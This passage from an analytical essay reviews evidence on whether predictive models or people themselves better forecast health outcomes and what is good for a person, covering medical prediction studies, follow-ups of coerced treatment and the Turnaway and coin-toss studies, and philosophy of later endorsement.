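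*Wearable movement-tracking data identify Parkinson's disease years before clinical diagnosis* (Schalkamp, Peall and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models could pick out 113 individual future patients from about 33,000 people, up to seven years before diagnosis. The best model, which used the movement data, had an average precision of 0.07. This means that roughly 7% of the people it flagged were future patients, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Choosing people at random would have given about 0.3%.

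A model that used symptoms known to precede Parkinson's scored only 0.01. But when the researchers removed people with related disorders from the comparison group, the symptoms did about as well as the sensor. The symptoms patients could have noticed were therefore informative, but hard to distinguish from signs of other illnesses.

The lead of up to seven years is also doubtful. Kahl, Schalkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Movement-Tracking for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease Detection*, point out that UK Biobank often recorded diagnoses several years late. Some people counted as future patients may already have had symptoms when they wore the sensor, so the models could have detected the disease before UK Biobank recorded it but after the patient noticed something was wrong.

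Kahl and colleagues tested the 2023 models on German and British groups that included people with a sleep disorder that usually leads to Parkinson's or a related dementia. The AUC fell from 0.72 in the original data to 0.59 and 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The new groups were small, and some of the people with the sleep disorder may never develop Parkinson's. Still, the result makes it less likely that the models had found a general early sign.

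To compare the model with people directly, researchers could ask people every year whether they were walking more slowly and why they thought that was. If people had noticed the change but blamed their age, and the model correctly attributed it to Parkinson's, the model would have identified the cause of something they had felt but misunderstood.

### Forecasts from medical records and a night's sleep

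Other models forecast hundreds of illnesses at once. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which works much like a language model but with diagnoses in place of words. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 people in UK Biobank. It estimates how likely each of more than 1,000 diseases is to come next for a person, using their past diagnoses, their age at each diagnosis, and facts such as sex, weight and smoking.

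The model's average AUC was 0.76 for people whose data the researchers had not used in training, 0.70 for forecasts ten years ahead, and 0.67 on Danish records. These figures take age and sex into account, but they don't measure how often a specific forecast comes true. When the researchers simulated people's health from the age of 60, 17% of the simulated diagnoses for the first year were right, compared with 12 to 13% using age and sex alone. After 20 years, fewer than 14% were right. Using more than age and sex therefore improved accuracy by about 4 or 5 percentage points at first, and by almost nothing later.

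Delphi-2M's predictions also reflected how the records had been compiled. Doctors diagnose most cases of septicaemia, a severe blood infection, in hospital, and some participants had no hospital records in the data. The model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with other hospital records as for people without them, partly because only the first group's records could show a hospital diagnosis.

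Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, present SleepFM, which they trained on recordings of brain activity, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing from about 65,000 people. They tested its forecasts on 5,019 patients of a Stanford sleep clinic. These are its average AUCs for predicting illnesses within six years, next to those of a simpler model without sleep data:

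| Type of illness | Age, sex, ethnicity and body mass index | One night's sleep, age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Neurological | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Mental | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Circulatory | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Cancers and other tumours | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Sleep data added information in every category, but less than the best individual results suggest. For example, SleepFM's AUC for prostate cancer was 0.90, but a model using only age and sex would also do well, because the disease occurs only in men and mostly in older ones.

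Most of the people in the SleepFM data had gone for a sleep study because they or their doctors suspected a problem. A first diagnosis counted as a future illness if it came more than seven days after the recording. Some patients may therefore have known at the time of the recording that something was wrong, or been waiting for test results. Neither SleepFM nor Delphi-2M was tested against people's own expectations about their health.

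### What people's ratings of their own health predict

Comparing Delphi-2M with people's own judgments of their health would have been a serious test. In many long-term studies, researchers ask people to rate their general health, often with a single question, and then record who dies. *Self-rated health in late adolescence as a predictor for mortality* reports that in UK Biobank, the source of Delphi-2M's training data, poor self-rated health was the strongest predictor of death among men and the third strongest among women. Delphi-2M did not use these ratings, although Shmatko and colleagues suggest adding them.

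Haring, Feng and colleagues (2011) compared people's ratings of their own quality of life with medical tests in *Self-perceived quality of life predicts mortality risk better than a multi-biomarker panel*. They followed 4,261 German adults for an average of 9.7 years, during which 456 died. The self-ratings predicted death better than a panel of biological measurements did. Combining the two predicted it best, so by the added-information test, each contained information the other lacked.

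People seem to draw on many sources when they rate their own health. According to *Self-rated health in individuals with and without disease*, they consider their diagnoses, symptoms, medication and what they can still do, and healthy people also think about their habits. They may also know about family illnesses that their own records don't mention. Some of this knowledge came from doctors, but people combine it with things that no doctor measured.

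The same paper notes that self-rated health adds less to a forecast when researchers measure more aspects of health. *The role of inflammation in the relationship of self-rated health with mortality* adds that after very thorough measurement, higher mortality tends to remain only among people with the worst ratings. In *Self-reported health as a predictor of mortality*, the ratings predicted death over a 25-year period even when the researchers accounted for clinical measures, but less strongly as the years passed.

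A model with enough data could therefore learn most of what a simple health rating reveals. But rating your health from "poor" to "excellent" is different from predicting what will happen to you. People might do better if researchers asked them for that prediction and gave them time to think.

### Patients' predictions of suicide attempts

Research on suicide is unusual because some studies did record such forecasts. In *Measuring the Suicidal Mind*, Nock, Park and colleagues (2010) gave 157 people who had come to a psychiatric emergency department an implicit association test, in which people sort words as quickly as they can by pressing one of two keys. Someone who associates death with themselves tends to respond faster when words about death and words about themselves share a key.

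People with this association had about six times the odds of attempting suicide in the next six months, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The test predicted attempts better than the patients or clinicians did, and better than known risk factors such as depression and earlier attempts. Six times the odds is less than six times the probability. If 10% of patients without the association attempted suicide, their odds would be 1 to 9, and those with it would have odds of 6 to 9, or a 40% chance.

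Medical Xpress (2010) describes a similar result from Nock's group, which asked 124 patients to name the colours of words on a screen. Those whose responses showed more attention to suicide-related words were more likely to attempt suicide within six months, even after the researchers accounted for the patients' and their clinicians' predictions.

The later evidence is weaker. *Understanding suicidal pathways through the lens of a Dual-System Model of Suicidality* cites a systematic review that found the implicit association test adequate for predicting suicidal thoughts and behaviour, though this finding rested on only a few studies. It also cites a meta-analysis in which the colour-naming test classified people poorly. In *Slower motor speed as a predictor of suicide attempts in high-risk youth*, young people who had already attempted suicide had stronger implicit associations with suicide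 than the comparison groups, but the task that predicted later attempts measured motor speed.

Even if a test reliably predicts better than patients do, it may not reveal anything they don't already know. *Exploring Implicit Emotional Associations With Death in Patients With Current Suicidal Ideation* notes that patients may conceal suicidal thoughts or may not be fully aware of them. A patient who wants to go home has a reason to tell the hospital that another attempt is unlikely. The test could then be more accurate than what the patient said, but no more accurate than what the patient privately expected. A patient who says that an attempt is likely may also get more help, and if that help prevents the attempt, an accurate warning will look like a mistake.

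People would have less reason to hide the truth if their forecasts were confidential, but confidentiality is hard to arrange. Researchers who learn that someone expects to attempt suicide can't just record the answer and wait to see whether it was right.

How researchers ask also matters. *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours*, a Swedish study of people who had come to psychiatric emergency services after harming themselves, found that 20.5% attempted suicide or died by suicide within six months. The severity of people's worst reported suicidal thoughts did not predict these outcomes once the researchers accounted for age, sex and earlier attempts.

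Repeated questions worked better in *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking* (Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2021), which followed 83 psychiatric inpatients. Adding patients' average level of suicidal thinking during their stay improved predictions of suicide attempts after discharge, and adding how that thinking changed from moment to moment improved the predictions further. The 83 patients are a small sample and the result needs repeating, but it suggests that patients can give useful warnings even if a single answer in an emergency department is a poor guide.

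A much vaguer expectation can also help predict later behavior. In *Adolescent Expectations of Early Death Predict Adult Risk Behaviors*, 2.4% of adolescents who gave themselves at most a 50% chance of living to 35 reported a suicide attempt when researchers questioned them as adults, compared with 1.0% of those who had been almost certain of reaching that age.

### Depression and mania

Suppose our job-seeker starts sending their assistant long messages at four in the morning, and it suggests they may be depressed. They reply that they are just busy. Doctors diagnose depression largely from what people say about their mood, sleep and interest in life, and no blood test can settle the question. If researchers train a model on such diagnoses, or on questionnaires, they are mostly using self-report as the standard of truth, as with the computer judgements of personality.

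This limits what a model can show about someone's mood today, but researchers can still compare its forecasts with the person's. In January, the model and the person could each predict whether the person will meet the criteria for depression in March. An interviewer who had seen neither forecast would then assess the person in March. The person would still supply much of the evidence, but their account in March could show that their January forecast was wrong.

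Current sensor results leave it unclear how well a model would detect a mental disorder before the person notices. SleepFM forecast mental disorders better than demographic facts did, but it was tested against diagnoses in medical records. Schalkamp and colleagues found that people moved less after a diagnosis of depression, but found no such drop before it. The sensors recorded each person for only one week, so the study could compare people with each other but could not detect a fall from someone's usual level of activity. A phone that someone has carried for years could detect such a fall.

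Constant monitoring also produces more false alarms. A detector that checks weekly for a relapse of depression, with a specificity of 95%, will give a person who stays well all year an average of 2.6 false alarms (52 × 0.05). After repeated warnings, that person might stop taking them seriously or start to worry about ordinary bad weeks.

A model may have its best chance of detecting illness before the person does in mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood. People who are becoming manic often notice the change but feel unusually well and don't think they are ill, while their phone may show that they have hardly slept and are making calls all night. Hospital admission is a more independent way to check the model's forecast than a questionnaire, though it will miss milder episodes. A partner or close friend should make a forecast too, since they might recognise the same signs without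 the phone data.

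## Which later verdict should count as the truth about a person's good

Researchers can check a forecast of mania against hospital records, but they have no such record of whether moving to another city was good for the person who moved. They therefore need another criterion to test the guidance reading of the claim, which says that a model is better than a person at identifying what is good for them. Researchers usually use what the person says later, but the answer can depend on when they ask and how they word the question.

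### Five possible verdicts

Suppose the job-seeker in our example ignores the assistant's advice and takes the job. Researchers could judge the advice by at least five standards:

| Verdict | What it measures | What the job-seeker reports |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction soon after | How the first weeks feel | 4 out of 10 after a month, because they know nobody |
| Endorsement after a fixed delay | Whether they judge the choice right on a set date | "It was the right choice", after two years |
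| Judgement after full information and reflection | What they would conclude if they knew how both paths would have gone | They learn that the manager they had quarrelled with left soon after they did, and now think they should have stayed |
| Sum of moment-to-moment experience | How they felt, from ratings at random times | An average of 5.8 out of 10, down from 6.5 before the move |
| Verdict on life as a whole | How much they value the life they have | 8 out of 10, up from 7 |

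The assistant's advice to stay was right by three of these standards, but wrong by endorsement and by the verdict on life as a whole. More data about the person would not resolve this disagreement, because the five standards measure different things.

### Experience and memory

People's memory of an experience can differ from how it felt at the time. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. When they had to repeat one of the trials, about two-thirds chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Their memories depended heavily on the worst moment and the end, and very little on how long the pain lasted.

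A verdict on two years in a new city could go wrong in the same way. Someone who was bored for 23 months and won a promotion in the last one might remember the whole period fondly. Ratings taken at random moments would avoid this error.

But the sum of those ratings measures only how people felt. Somebody who trains for a hard profession may feel worse on most days than they would have in an easier job, and still reasonably think it was worth it. Kahneman later accepted that a measure of well-being has to include both what people want from their lives and how they feel while living them. Moment-to-moment ratings are therefore the better evidence about whether the two years were pleasant, but they aren't grounds for rejecting the person's own judgment of whether those years were worthwhile.

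### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, set the standard that a nudge should make people better off, as judged by themselves. A nudge steers people's choices without removing any options, for example by sending reminders or enrolling them in a pension automatically. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) describes people's own judgements as a good but imperfect test of their welfare.

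The standard works well when people already know what they want. One of Sunstein's examples is a man with heart disease who wants to take his medicines but forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, he takes the medicines, and he is glad he was reminded. He would also have approved of the reminders beforehand.

In a harder example, Mary's health insurer automatically puts her on a cheap plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If she had started on an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that instead. Her approval can't show which plan is better for her, because she would approve of either. Sunstein replies that the standard still rules out any plan she would dislike. To choose among the rest, he suggests measuring people's welfare directly or looking at what well-informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

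The economist Robert Sugden objects that the standard clearly applies only to people who admit to a self-control problem, and he expects them to be few. For everyone else, it seems to rely on hidden preferences that people would reveal if they were unbiased, and he doubts such preferences exist. For example, a cafeteria's layout can change what people eat even if they make no mistake in reasoning.

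Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had a self-control problem, and 70% said they did. He also accepts that nudging is mildly paternalistic. The standard is meant to ensure that nudges serve people's own ends, much as a driver sets the destination and uses a GPS device to find the route. That is a good model for an assistant if the job-seeker knows that they want to live near their sister, but it helps less if they are asking the assistant what to want.

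### Being glad and having chosen well

People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that this reasoning can fail even when the later gladness is entirely reasonable. Consider a fourteen-year-old who is deciding whether to have a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad that the child exists. She will not be deceived about anything, and nobody could reasonably ask her to wish her child away. But she should wait, because her life would go much better if she did. Her later preference will be reasonable because she will love the child, but she does not have that love when she has to decide.

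The job-seeker could be in a similar position. If they meet their partner in the new city, they probably won't be able to wish they had stayed home, even if their work, finances and friendships are all worse than they would have been there. Their endorsement would be sincere, but it would be poor evidence that taking the job was a good decision.

Asking people how glad they are does not solve the problem, because the stronger feeling can favour the worse choice. Harman describes a woman with four children who is barely managing to balance family and career. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. Yet if she had the child, she would be intensely glad of it, and if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad that she had been prudent.

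Harman still thinks later gladness is usually a good sign that a choice was the better one. If she works on a paper tonight instead of going to a film, she will be glad tomorrow because working really was the better option. Gladness is not a good sign if it comes from misleading evidence, from love for someone the choice brought into the person's life, or from the person having changed so much that they can't identify with who they would otherwise have been. Researchers could ask about each of these before counting an endorsement.

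The answer also depends on how the question is worded. Harman's mother of five would recognise that it would have been wiser not to have the fifth child, though she could not bear the thought of the child not existing. She would therefore say yes to "Are you glad you did it?" and no to "Was it a wise choice?" Many people may not distinguish these questions. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses the objection that, for this reason, parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood.

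### Choices that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies experiences that change the values by which people judge them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done so, and they tell you it is wonderful. But they judge it as vampires, and you can't find out what it is like without becoming one.

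In an overview of the debate, Villiger distinguishes two changes that such experiences can cause. People learn something they could not have learned any other way, and their point of view changes radically. The change can also be gradual, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives love as an example. The length of the delay in a follow-up study therefore matters, because a verdict after six months may reflect different values from one after five years.

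Harman replies to Paul that people can still choose rationally by relying on the testimony of others who have had the experience. That helps the person deciding, but a researcher who hears only from vampires has no verdict from anyone who chose not to become one. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that people's own judgements about life-changing decisions may not identify a single best option, since they might be happy with either choice. They think measures of welfare might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

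### Weighing earlier and later selves

One possible repair is to require the person's approval both before and after the choice. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that this isn't enough. In one example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child, and the numbers show how much they value each life:

| When they are asked | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
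| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After deciding not to adopt | 120 | 128 |

This person prefers parenthood before adopting and still prefers it afterwards, so adoption passes the test. But they end up with a life they value at 12, when they could have had one they valued at 120.

Pettigrew's solution is to treat the person as a group of earlier and later selves and take a weighted average of their values. If w is the weight of the present self,

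value of adopting = w × 128 + (1 − w) × 12

With a weight of three-quarters, this is 99, which is less than 120, so the person should not adopt. The same method can favour a life that the person doesn't currently want. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone values the child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after becoming a parent. With the same weights, adopting has a value of 38, compared with 12 for remaining child-free.

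Nobody can observe these weights, and Pettigrew accepts that many people have never settled on any, so a researcher who fills them in may be choosing the answer. In these two examples, however, the weights hardly matter. The first recommendation changes only if the present self gets more than about 93% of the weight, and the second only above about 97%. Researchers could report the range of weights for which a piece of advice counts as right, and treat the verdict as undecided if small changes in the weights reverse it.

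Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, proposes a simpler rule for cases like that of a philosopher who can take a teaching post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life they choose. According to Bykvist, we should compare how much the philosopher would value each life while living it, and disregard what they would think of the fiddler's life if they had chosen Oxford.

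This rule compares how highly people value their lives, while gladness depends on the gap between the life they have and the alternative. Suppose Harman's mother of five values her life at 5 and the thought of life without her youngest at −10. If she had stopped at four children, she would have valued her life at 8 and the thought of life with a fifth at 6. The gap is much larger with the fifth child (15 against 2), but she values her life more highly without the fifth child (8 against 5). A survey with only the question "Would you do it again?" would miss this difference. But if her love for the child also raised her rating of her whole life above 8, Bykvist's rule would favour the fifth child and Harman's objection would apply again.

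The rule also assumes that an 8 from the philosopher means the same as an 8 from the fiddler. Bykvist answers that people compare strength of feeling all the time, as when they say that one person loves their partner more than another does. This is reasonable for large differences, but a one-point gap on a survey could reflect how each person uses the scale. *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (Bykvist, 2022) considers a similar principle for different periods of the same life, and *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (Moreno, 2025) rejects it.

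### What a usable verdict requires

No adviser can reliably predict a verdict that changes from one week to the next, so a usable verdict must have high test-retest consistency. The person also needs to know something about the alternative. If the job-seeker endorses the move without knowing that their old manager has left, they are comparing the new job with an outdated picture of the old one. Researchers could tell them what has changed at their old workplace and how similar people who stayed have fared.

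Correcting how people reason about these facts is harder. Pettigrew discusses a nudge that raises someone's pension contributions from £140 to £200 a month. Whether that person would approve of the nudge on ideal reflection depends on whether it is irrational to care much less about one's retired self than about one's present self, and experts disagree about that. Pettigrew concludes that we should nearly always use the person's own view of what is rational. Even with perfect information, a person's possible selves might not agree. Bykvist points out that someone who wants to be honest wants this even for a future in which they no longer care about honesty.

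A usable verdict must also be independent of the adviser. Sunstein describes a patient who is unsure about an operation and will agree with whatever his doctor advises. If an assistant recommends a job and then spends two years pointing out how well it is going, the assistant may be partly responsible for the user's endorsement. Someone else should therefore collect the verdict, although this cannot undo any influence the assistant has already had.

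Finally, the verdict should not depend on which path the person took. This is the hardest requirement to meet, because most people see only one path.

### How random advice can score 90%

Suppose 100 people each have a job offer in another city, and 90% of people will endorse their choice whether they move or stay. An adviser tosses a coin to decide what to tell each person, and everybody follows the advice. About 90 of them later say the choice was right for them, so the adviser scores 90% despite knowing nothing about them.

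A model that scores 92% in the same test may have achieved very little. How little depends on what people would have thought of the path they did not take, for example:

| Which path the person would endorse | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Either | 80 |
| Only taking the job | 10 |
| Only staying | 10 |

The advice makes a difference to the endorsement of only 20 people. If q is the share of those 20 who get the right advice, the adviser's score is

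80% + 20% × q

| Adviser | Right advice among the 20 (q) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong whenever it matters | 0% | 80% |
| Coin | 50% | 90% |
| Model | 60% | 92% |
| Right whenever it matters | 100% | 100% |

The model was right for 12 of these 20 people, and the coin would be right for about 10. Even if an adviser were wrong for all 20, 80% of its users would still endorse their choice.

It is also possible that 90 people would endorse whichever path they took and the other 10 would endorse neither. The endorsement rate on each path would still be 90%, but even a perfect adviser could do no better than the coin. Nobody can tell from the endorsements which situation holds, because each person has judged only the path they took.

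People who would endorse either path may still gain a lot from good advice. Harman's fourteen-year-old would be glad either way, though one of her options is much better than the other. Someone who would rate their life 6 after taking the job and 8 after staying might say in both cases that they made the right choice. Researchers could detect the two-point difference by asking for a rating of life as a whole, but only if they can estimate what the rating would have been on the other path.

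### Naming the verdict in advance

People could choose the standard themselves before they act. The job-seeker might write, "Judge this by how I rate my life as a whole in two years, and by whether I see my sister every week." This prevents anyone from picking a more flattering standard afterwards. It also lets the person decide how much their later opinion should count, which is better than having a researcher guess.

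The guidance reading then becomes easier to test. The model and the person can each forecast what the named verdict would be if the person took the job and if they stayed. The model has to predict more accurately than the person which path would do better by a standard the person has accepted, but it does not have to know what is good for people in general.

However, naming a standard does not show what would have happened on the other path. If the job-seeker names endorsement after two years as the standard, a coin flip can still score 90%. The assistant may also influence the standard, particularly if it helps the job-seeker write it.

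When people write the standard beforehand, they can also leave out things they do not yet value. Harman gives the example of someone considering the Army Reserves who has no wish to become tougher or more respectful of authority, but would value both after joining. Harman denies that this future approval is a reason to join. But under a standard written beforehand, these changes would not count in the person's favor even if they turned out to be good for them.

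After two years, the job-seeker might meet their own standard but say that it didn't measure what mattered. Researchers could record both the verdict by that standard and the person's later verdict, and count the advice as clearly right or wrong only when the two agree. That would be a cautious rule for most decisions, but it would exclude many of the choices that change people most, which are often the ones they most want advice about.

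## Studies that follow people up and ask whether they chose well

Doctors, clinic rules and coin tosses have sometimes determined major decisions in people's lives, and researchers have later asked some of those people whether the outcome was right for them. Their answers are the closest existing evidence on the guidance reading of the claim, although no AI model made any of these decisions.

### Patients who saw no need for hospital

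Psychiatrists admit some patients against their will, on the assumption that illness keeps them from seeing that they need care. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Alan Stone defended this practice with what he called the "thank you" theory: after treatment, patients may be grateful that somebody overrode their refusal. Researchers can test this theory by asking patients afterward what they think of the decision.

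Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients at two American hospitals within two days of admission, and 62% of them again some weeks after discharge. Of those interviewed twice, 64 had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, and 33 of these (52%) later said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had originally thought they needed it changed their minds.

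But many of the patients who saw no need for hospital had gone in voluntarily, and voluntary patients were more likely to change their minds. Among the involuntary patients who had seen no need, whom the hospital had most clearly overruled, only 39% later agreed with it. The proportion was similar in an older and smaller study, *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory* (Beck and Golowka, 1988). It questioned just under 40 involuntary patients who had doubted the value of their stay, and 15 of them had come to see it as helpful by the time they left.

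Patients who changed their minds were not necessarily grateful. Those in Gardner's study felt just as coerced after discharge as they had at admission. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been admitted. Researchers will therefore find more support for the doctors if they ask about need rather than gratitude.

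Approval also varies with time and place. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers ten European countries, where 63% of the patients interviewed after three months approved of their admission. Approval was 58% among those whom staff had medicated by force and 65% among the rest. Between hospitals, it ranged from 46% in Örebro, Sweden, to 86% in Naples, Italy, and differences in patients' diagnosis, symptoms and background did not explain the gap. If patients would approve of the same doctor's decision in Naples but not in Örebro, their verdicts partly measure the hospital or local procedures, not only the doctor's insight into the patient.

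Patients are not always more likely to approve of their admission when researchers wait longer to ask. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* reports that only 40% of involuntary patients in an English study considered their admission justified a year later. It also reports that nearly a third of involuntary patients in Norway said, just after admission, that they wanted to be in hospital. Some patients who approve later may therefore have approved from the start, in which case nobody knew better than they did.

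### The patients nobody reached

The English researchers identified 1,570 eligible patients, interviewed 778 of them at the start and reached 396 a year later. If a is the share of patients who answer the later question and r is the share of those who approve, the share of all patients who approve must lie between

a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

Here a is 25% and r is 40%, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 85%. The extremes are unlikely, because they assume that the missing patients all disapproved or all approved. But patients who drop out may well differ from those who answer. Those who answered after a year were older and more likely to be women. Beck and Golowka warned that their interviews were skewed towards patients with good outcomes.

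Even if every patient had answered, nobody would know how they would have judged being sent home. The doctors also did not record predictions of which patients would later approve. These studies can therefore show how often patients accept a decision that somebody else made, but not whether doctors can predict which patients will accept it.

### Eating disorders

People with anorexia often resist treatment because they are trying to avoid gaining weight. Guarda and colleagues (2007), in *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*, followed 139 patients in a specialist eating disorder programme. At admission, 46 did not agree that they needed to be there. Two weeks later, 20 of these (43%) had changed their minds.

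| Patients who saw no need at admission | Number | Changed their minds within two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| Under 18 | 16 | 3 (19%) |

All the adults were formally voluntary patients, though many such patients enter hospital under pressure from family, doctors or employers. The under-18s, whose parents had admitted them, came closest to having their choice overridden, and they were the least likely to change their minds. The patients were still in treatment when they answered the second questionnaire. Of 299 potential participants, 160 refused or did not complete both questionnaires, and their stays were shorter on average. Some may have left because they still thought they did not belong in hospital.

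Interviews suggest that patients can approve of compulsory treatment and still dislike it. The 29 young women interviewed for Tan, Stewart and colleagues' *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010) thought compulsory treatment was appropriate when anorexia threatened a patient's life. In *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders*, people described hospital treatment mostly negatively, but many acknowledged afterwards that they had needed it.

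### The Turnaway Study

The Turnaway Study followed women who obtained an abortion and women who were turned away. Its researchers recruited them from 2008 to 2010 at 30 clinics in the United States. *The effect of abortion on having and achieving aspirational one-year plans* explains that each clinic had a limit on how late in pregnancy it would perform an abortion. Women who came up to two weeks before the limit obtained one, and those who came up to three weeks after it were turned away. A third group had abortions in the first three months of pregnancy.

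Researchers interviewed the women every six months for five years. According to *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years*, 452 had obtained an abortion just before the limit and 231 had been turned away. Both groups had wanted an abortion, and a difference of a few weeks largely determined who got one. They are therefore easier to compare than women who chose an abortion and women who chose to give birth, although they were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

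In *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States*, 95% of the women who had an abortion said at each interview over the first three years that it had been the right decision for them. The result was similar after five years. Of the women who had been turned away, about 65% said a week later that they still wished they could have had the abortion. That fell to 12% after the birth and 4% after five years.

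Most women in each group had thus come to accept their path, so an outsider who predicted that every woman would accept hers would have been right about nearly all of them. The figures do not show which path was better for the women, and the two questions were different. Like Harman's fourteen-year-old, a woman may love her child and still think the other path would have been wiser.

The women who had found the decision difficult, or whose pregnancy had been more planned, were less likely to say afterwards that the abortion had been right for them. A model that predicted later doubts from these facts would be using information the women already had when they made the decision.

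Critics question both the sample and the measure. Only about 38% of eligible women agreed to take part, and women who expected to find the interviews distressing may have been less willing. *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction* argues for a more representative sample and for scales that measure more than whether a decision was right. It reports a survey of 1,000 American women aged 41 to 45, recruited through an online panel. This avoids recruiting at clinics, but it relies on memories of decisions that may be decades old, and people also choose whether to join a panel.

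### Letting a coin decide

For *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020), the economist Steven Levitt assigned major decisions at random by setting up a website in 2013 where undecided people could toss a virtual coin. He recruited them mainly through media connected with his *Freakonomics* books, and within about a year they had made 22,511 usable tosses. The most common important question was "Should I quit my job?", with 2,186 tosses. In most cases heads meant making a change and tails meant leaving things as they were. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later, and also surveyed friends or relatives whom some of them had named.

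Before the coin toss, people estimated how likely they were to make the change. Their estimates were informative but too extreme. On important questions, an estimate 10 percentage points higher was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the share who changed. Among people who were 100% certain they would change, about 80% had done so within two months if the coin came up for change, and fewer than half had if it came up against.

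Many people ignored the coin. Two months later, 56% had followed the toss on important questions, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Heads raised the chance of an important change by 11 percentage points.

Levitt could not simply compare people who changed with people who didn't, since they differed in age, income and much else. The coin solves this problem, because those who got heads and those who got tails were alike on average before the toss. If the coin affected happiness only by affecting what people did, then

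effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

This gives the average effect on the people whom the coin swayed. The results for important decisions were:

| Outcome | Gap between changers and others | Estimated effect of changing | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness after two months (10-point scale) | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
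| Happiness after six months (10-point scale) | 1.01 | 2.15 | 0.65 |
| Decision was correct, after two months (0 to 1) | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Would decide the same way again, after two months (0 to 1) | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing decisions. The estimate of 2.15 points is large, but it comes from a difference of only about 0.24 points in happiness between people who got heads and people who got tails (2.15 multiplied by the 11-percentage-point difference in behaviour). If getting heads had raised happiness by 0.1 points in some other way, for instance because Levitt had encouraged people to act, the estimate would be too high by about 0.9 points.

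The results for single questions are much less certain. Quitting a job appeared to raise happiness after six months by 5.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 9.7. The coin had changed almost nobody's behaviour on the question "Should I move?" after two months, so the formula produced an effect of 56 points on a 10-point scale. The experiment therefore provides no useful evidence on whether our job-seeker should move to another city.

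An obvious objection is that the participants selected themselves. They were mostly young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to let a coin influence their lives. The estimates apply to people who were close to undecided, so they don't give someone who is sure about staying in their job a reason to quit.

Levitt used reports from friends and relatives to check what participants said about themselves. Both groups reported about the same gap in happiness between participants who had made a change and those who had not. But there were too few reports from friends and relatives to check the estimated effect of changing. People who had followed the coin were also 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to return the surveys, so the figures exaggerate the coin's influence on behaviour.

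The experiment also found only a weak correlation, 0.18 across all questions, between people's happiness after two months and their belief that they had made the correct decision. On important questions, when people were asked whether they would decide the same way again, their average answer was 0.89 out of 1, although the advice they had received was random.

If Levitt's estimates are right, an adviser could have helped these undecided people, on average, by telling all of them to make the change. To show that it knew them individually, a model would have to do better than this rule by identifying the people who should not make the change.

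### Predicting one's own regret

Levitt suggests that some people may have let the coin decide because they expected to feel less regret about a choice they had not controlled. Research on smaller disappointments gives reason to doubt such expectations. In *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004), students overestimated how much more regret they would feel after narrowly losing a contest than after clearly losing it. Underground passengers made the same mistake about narrowly missing a train. Gilbert and colleagues think that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise, and may therefore pay to avoid regrets they would never have felt.

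However, people do not always overestimate their future regret. The subjects in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* did overestimate the regret they would feel when they unexpectedly failed in a negotiation after making a reasonably high offer. But students who received better marks than they had expected overestimated how much they would rejoice and slightly underestimated their regret. An adviser who always told people to expect less regret would therefore make some forecasts worse.

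These are errors of calibration, so people may still know which of two choices they will regret more, which is what they need to know when choosing. Missing a train is also a poor model for leaving a job, which can have consequences for years.

### Models that predict regret

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could forecast regret about using social media, which people do many times a day. For a week, 21 people wore a cheap smartwatch and let an app log their phone use. Together they rated their regret after 1,445 social media sessions. The model used only what the phone and watch had recorded before each session began.

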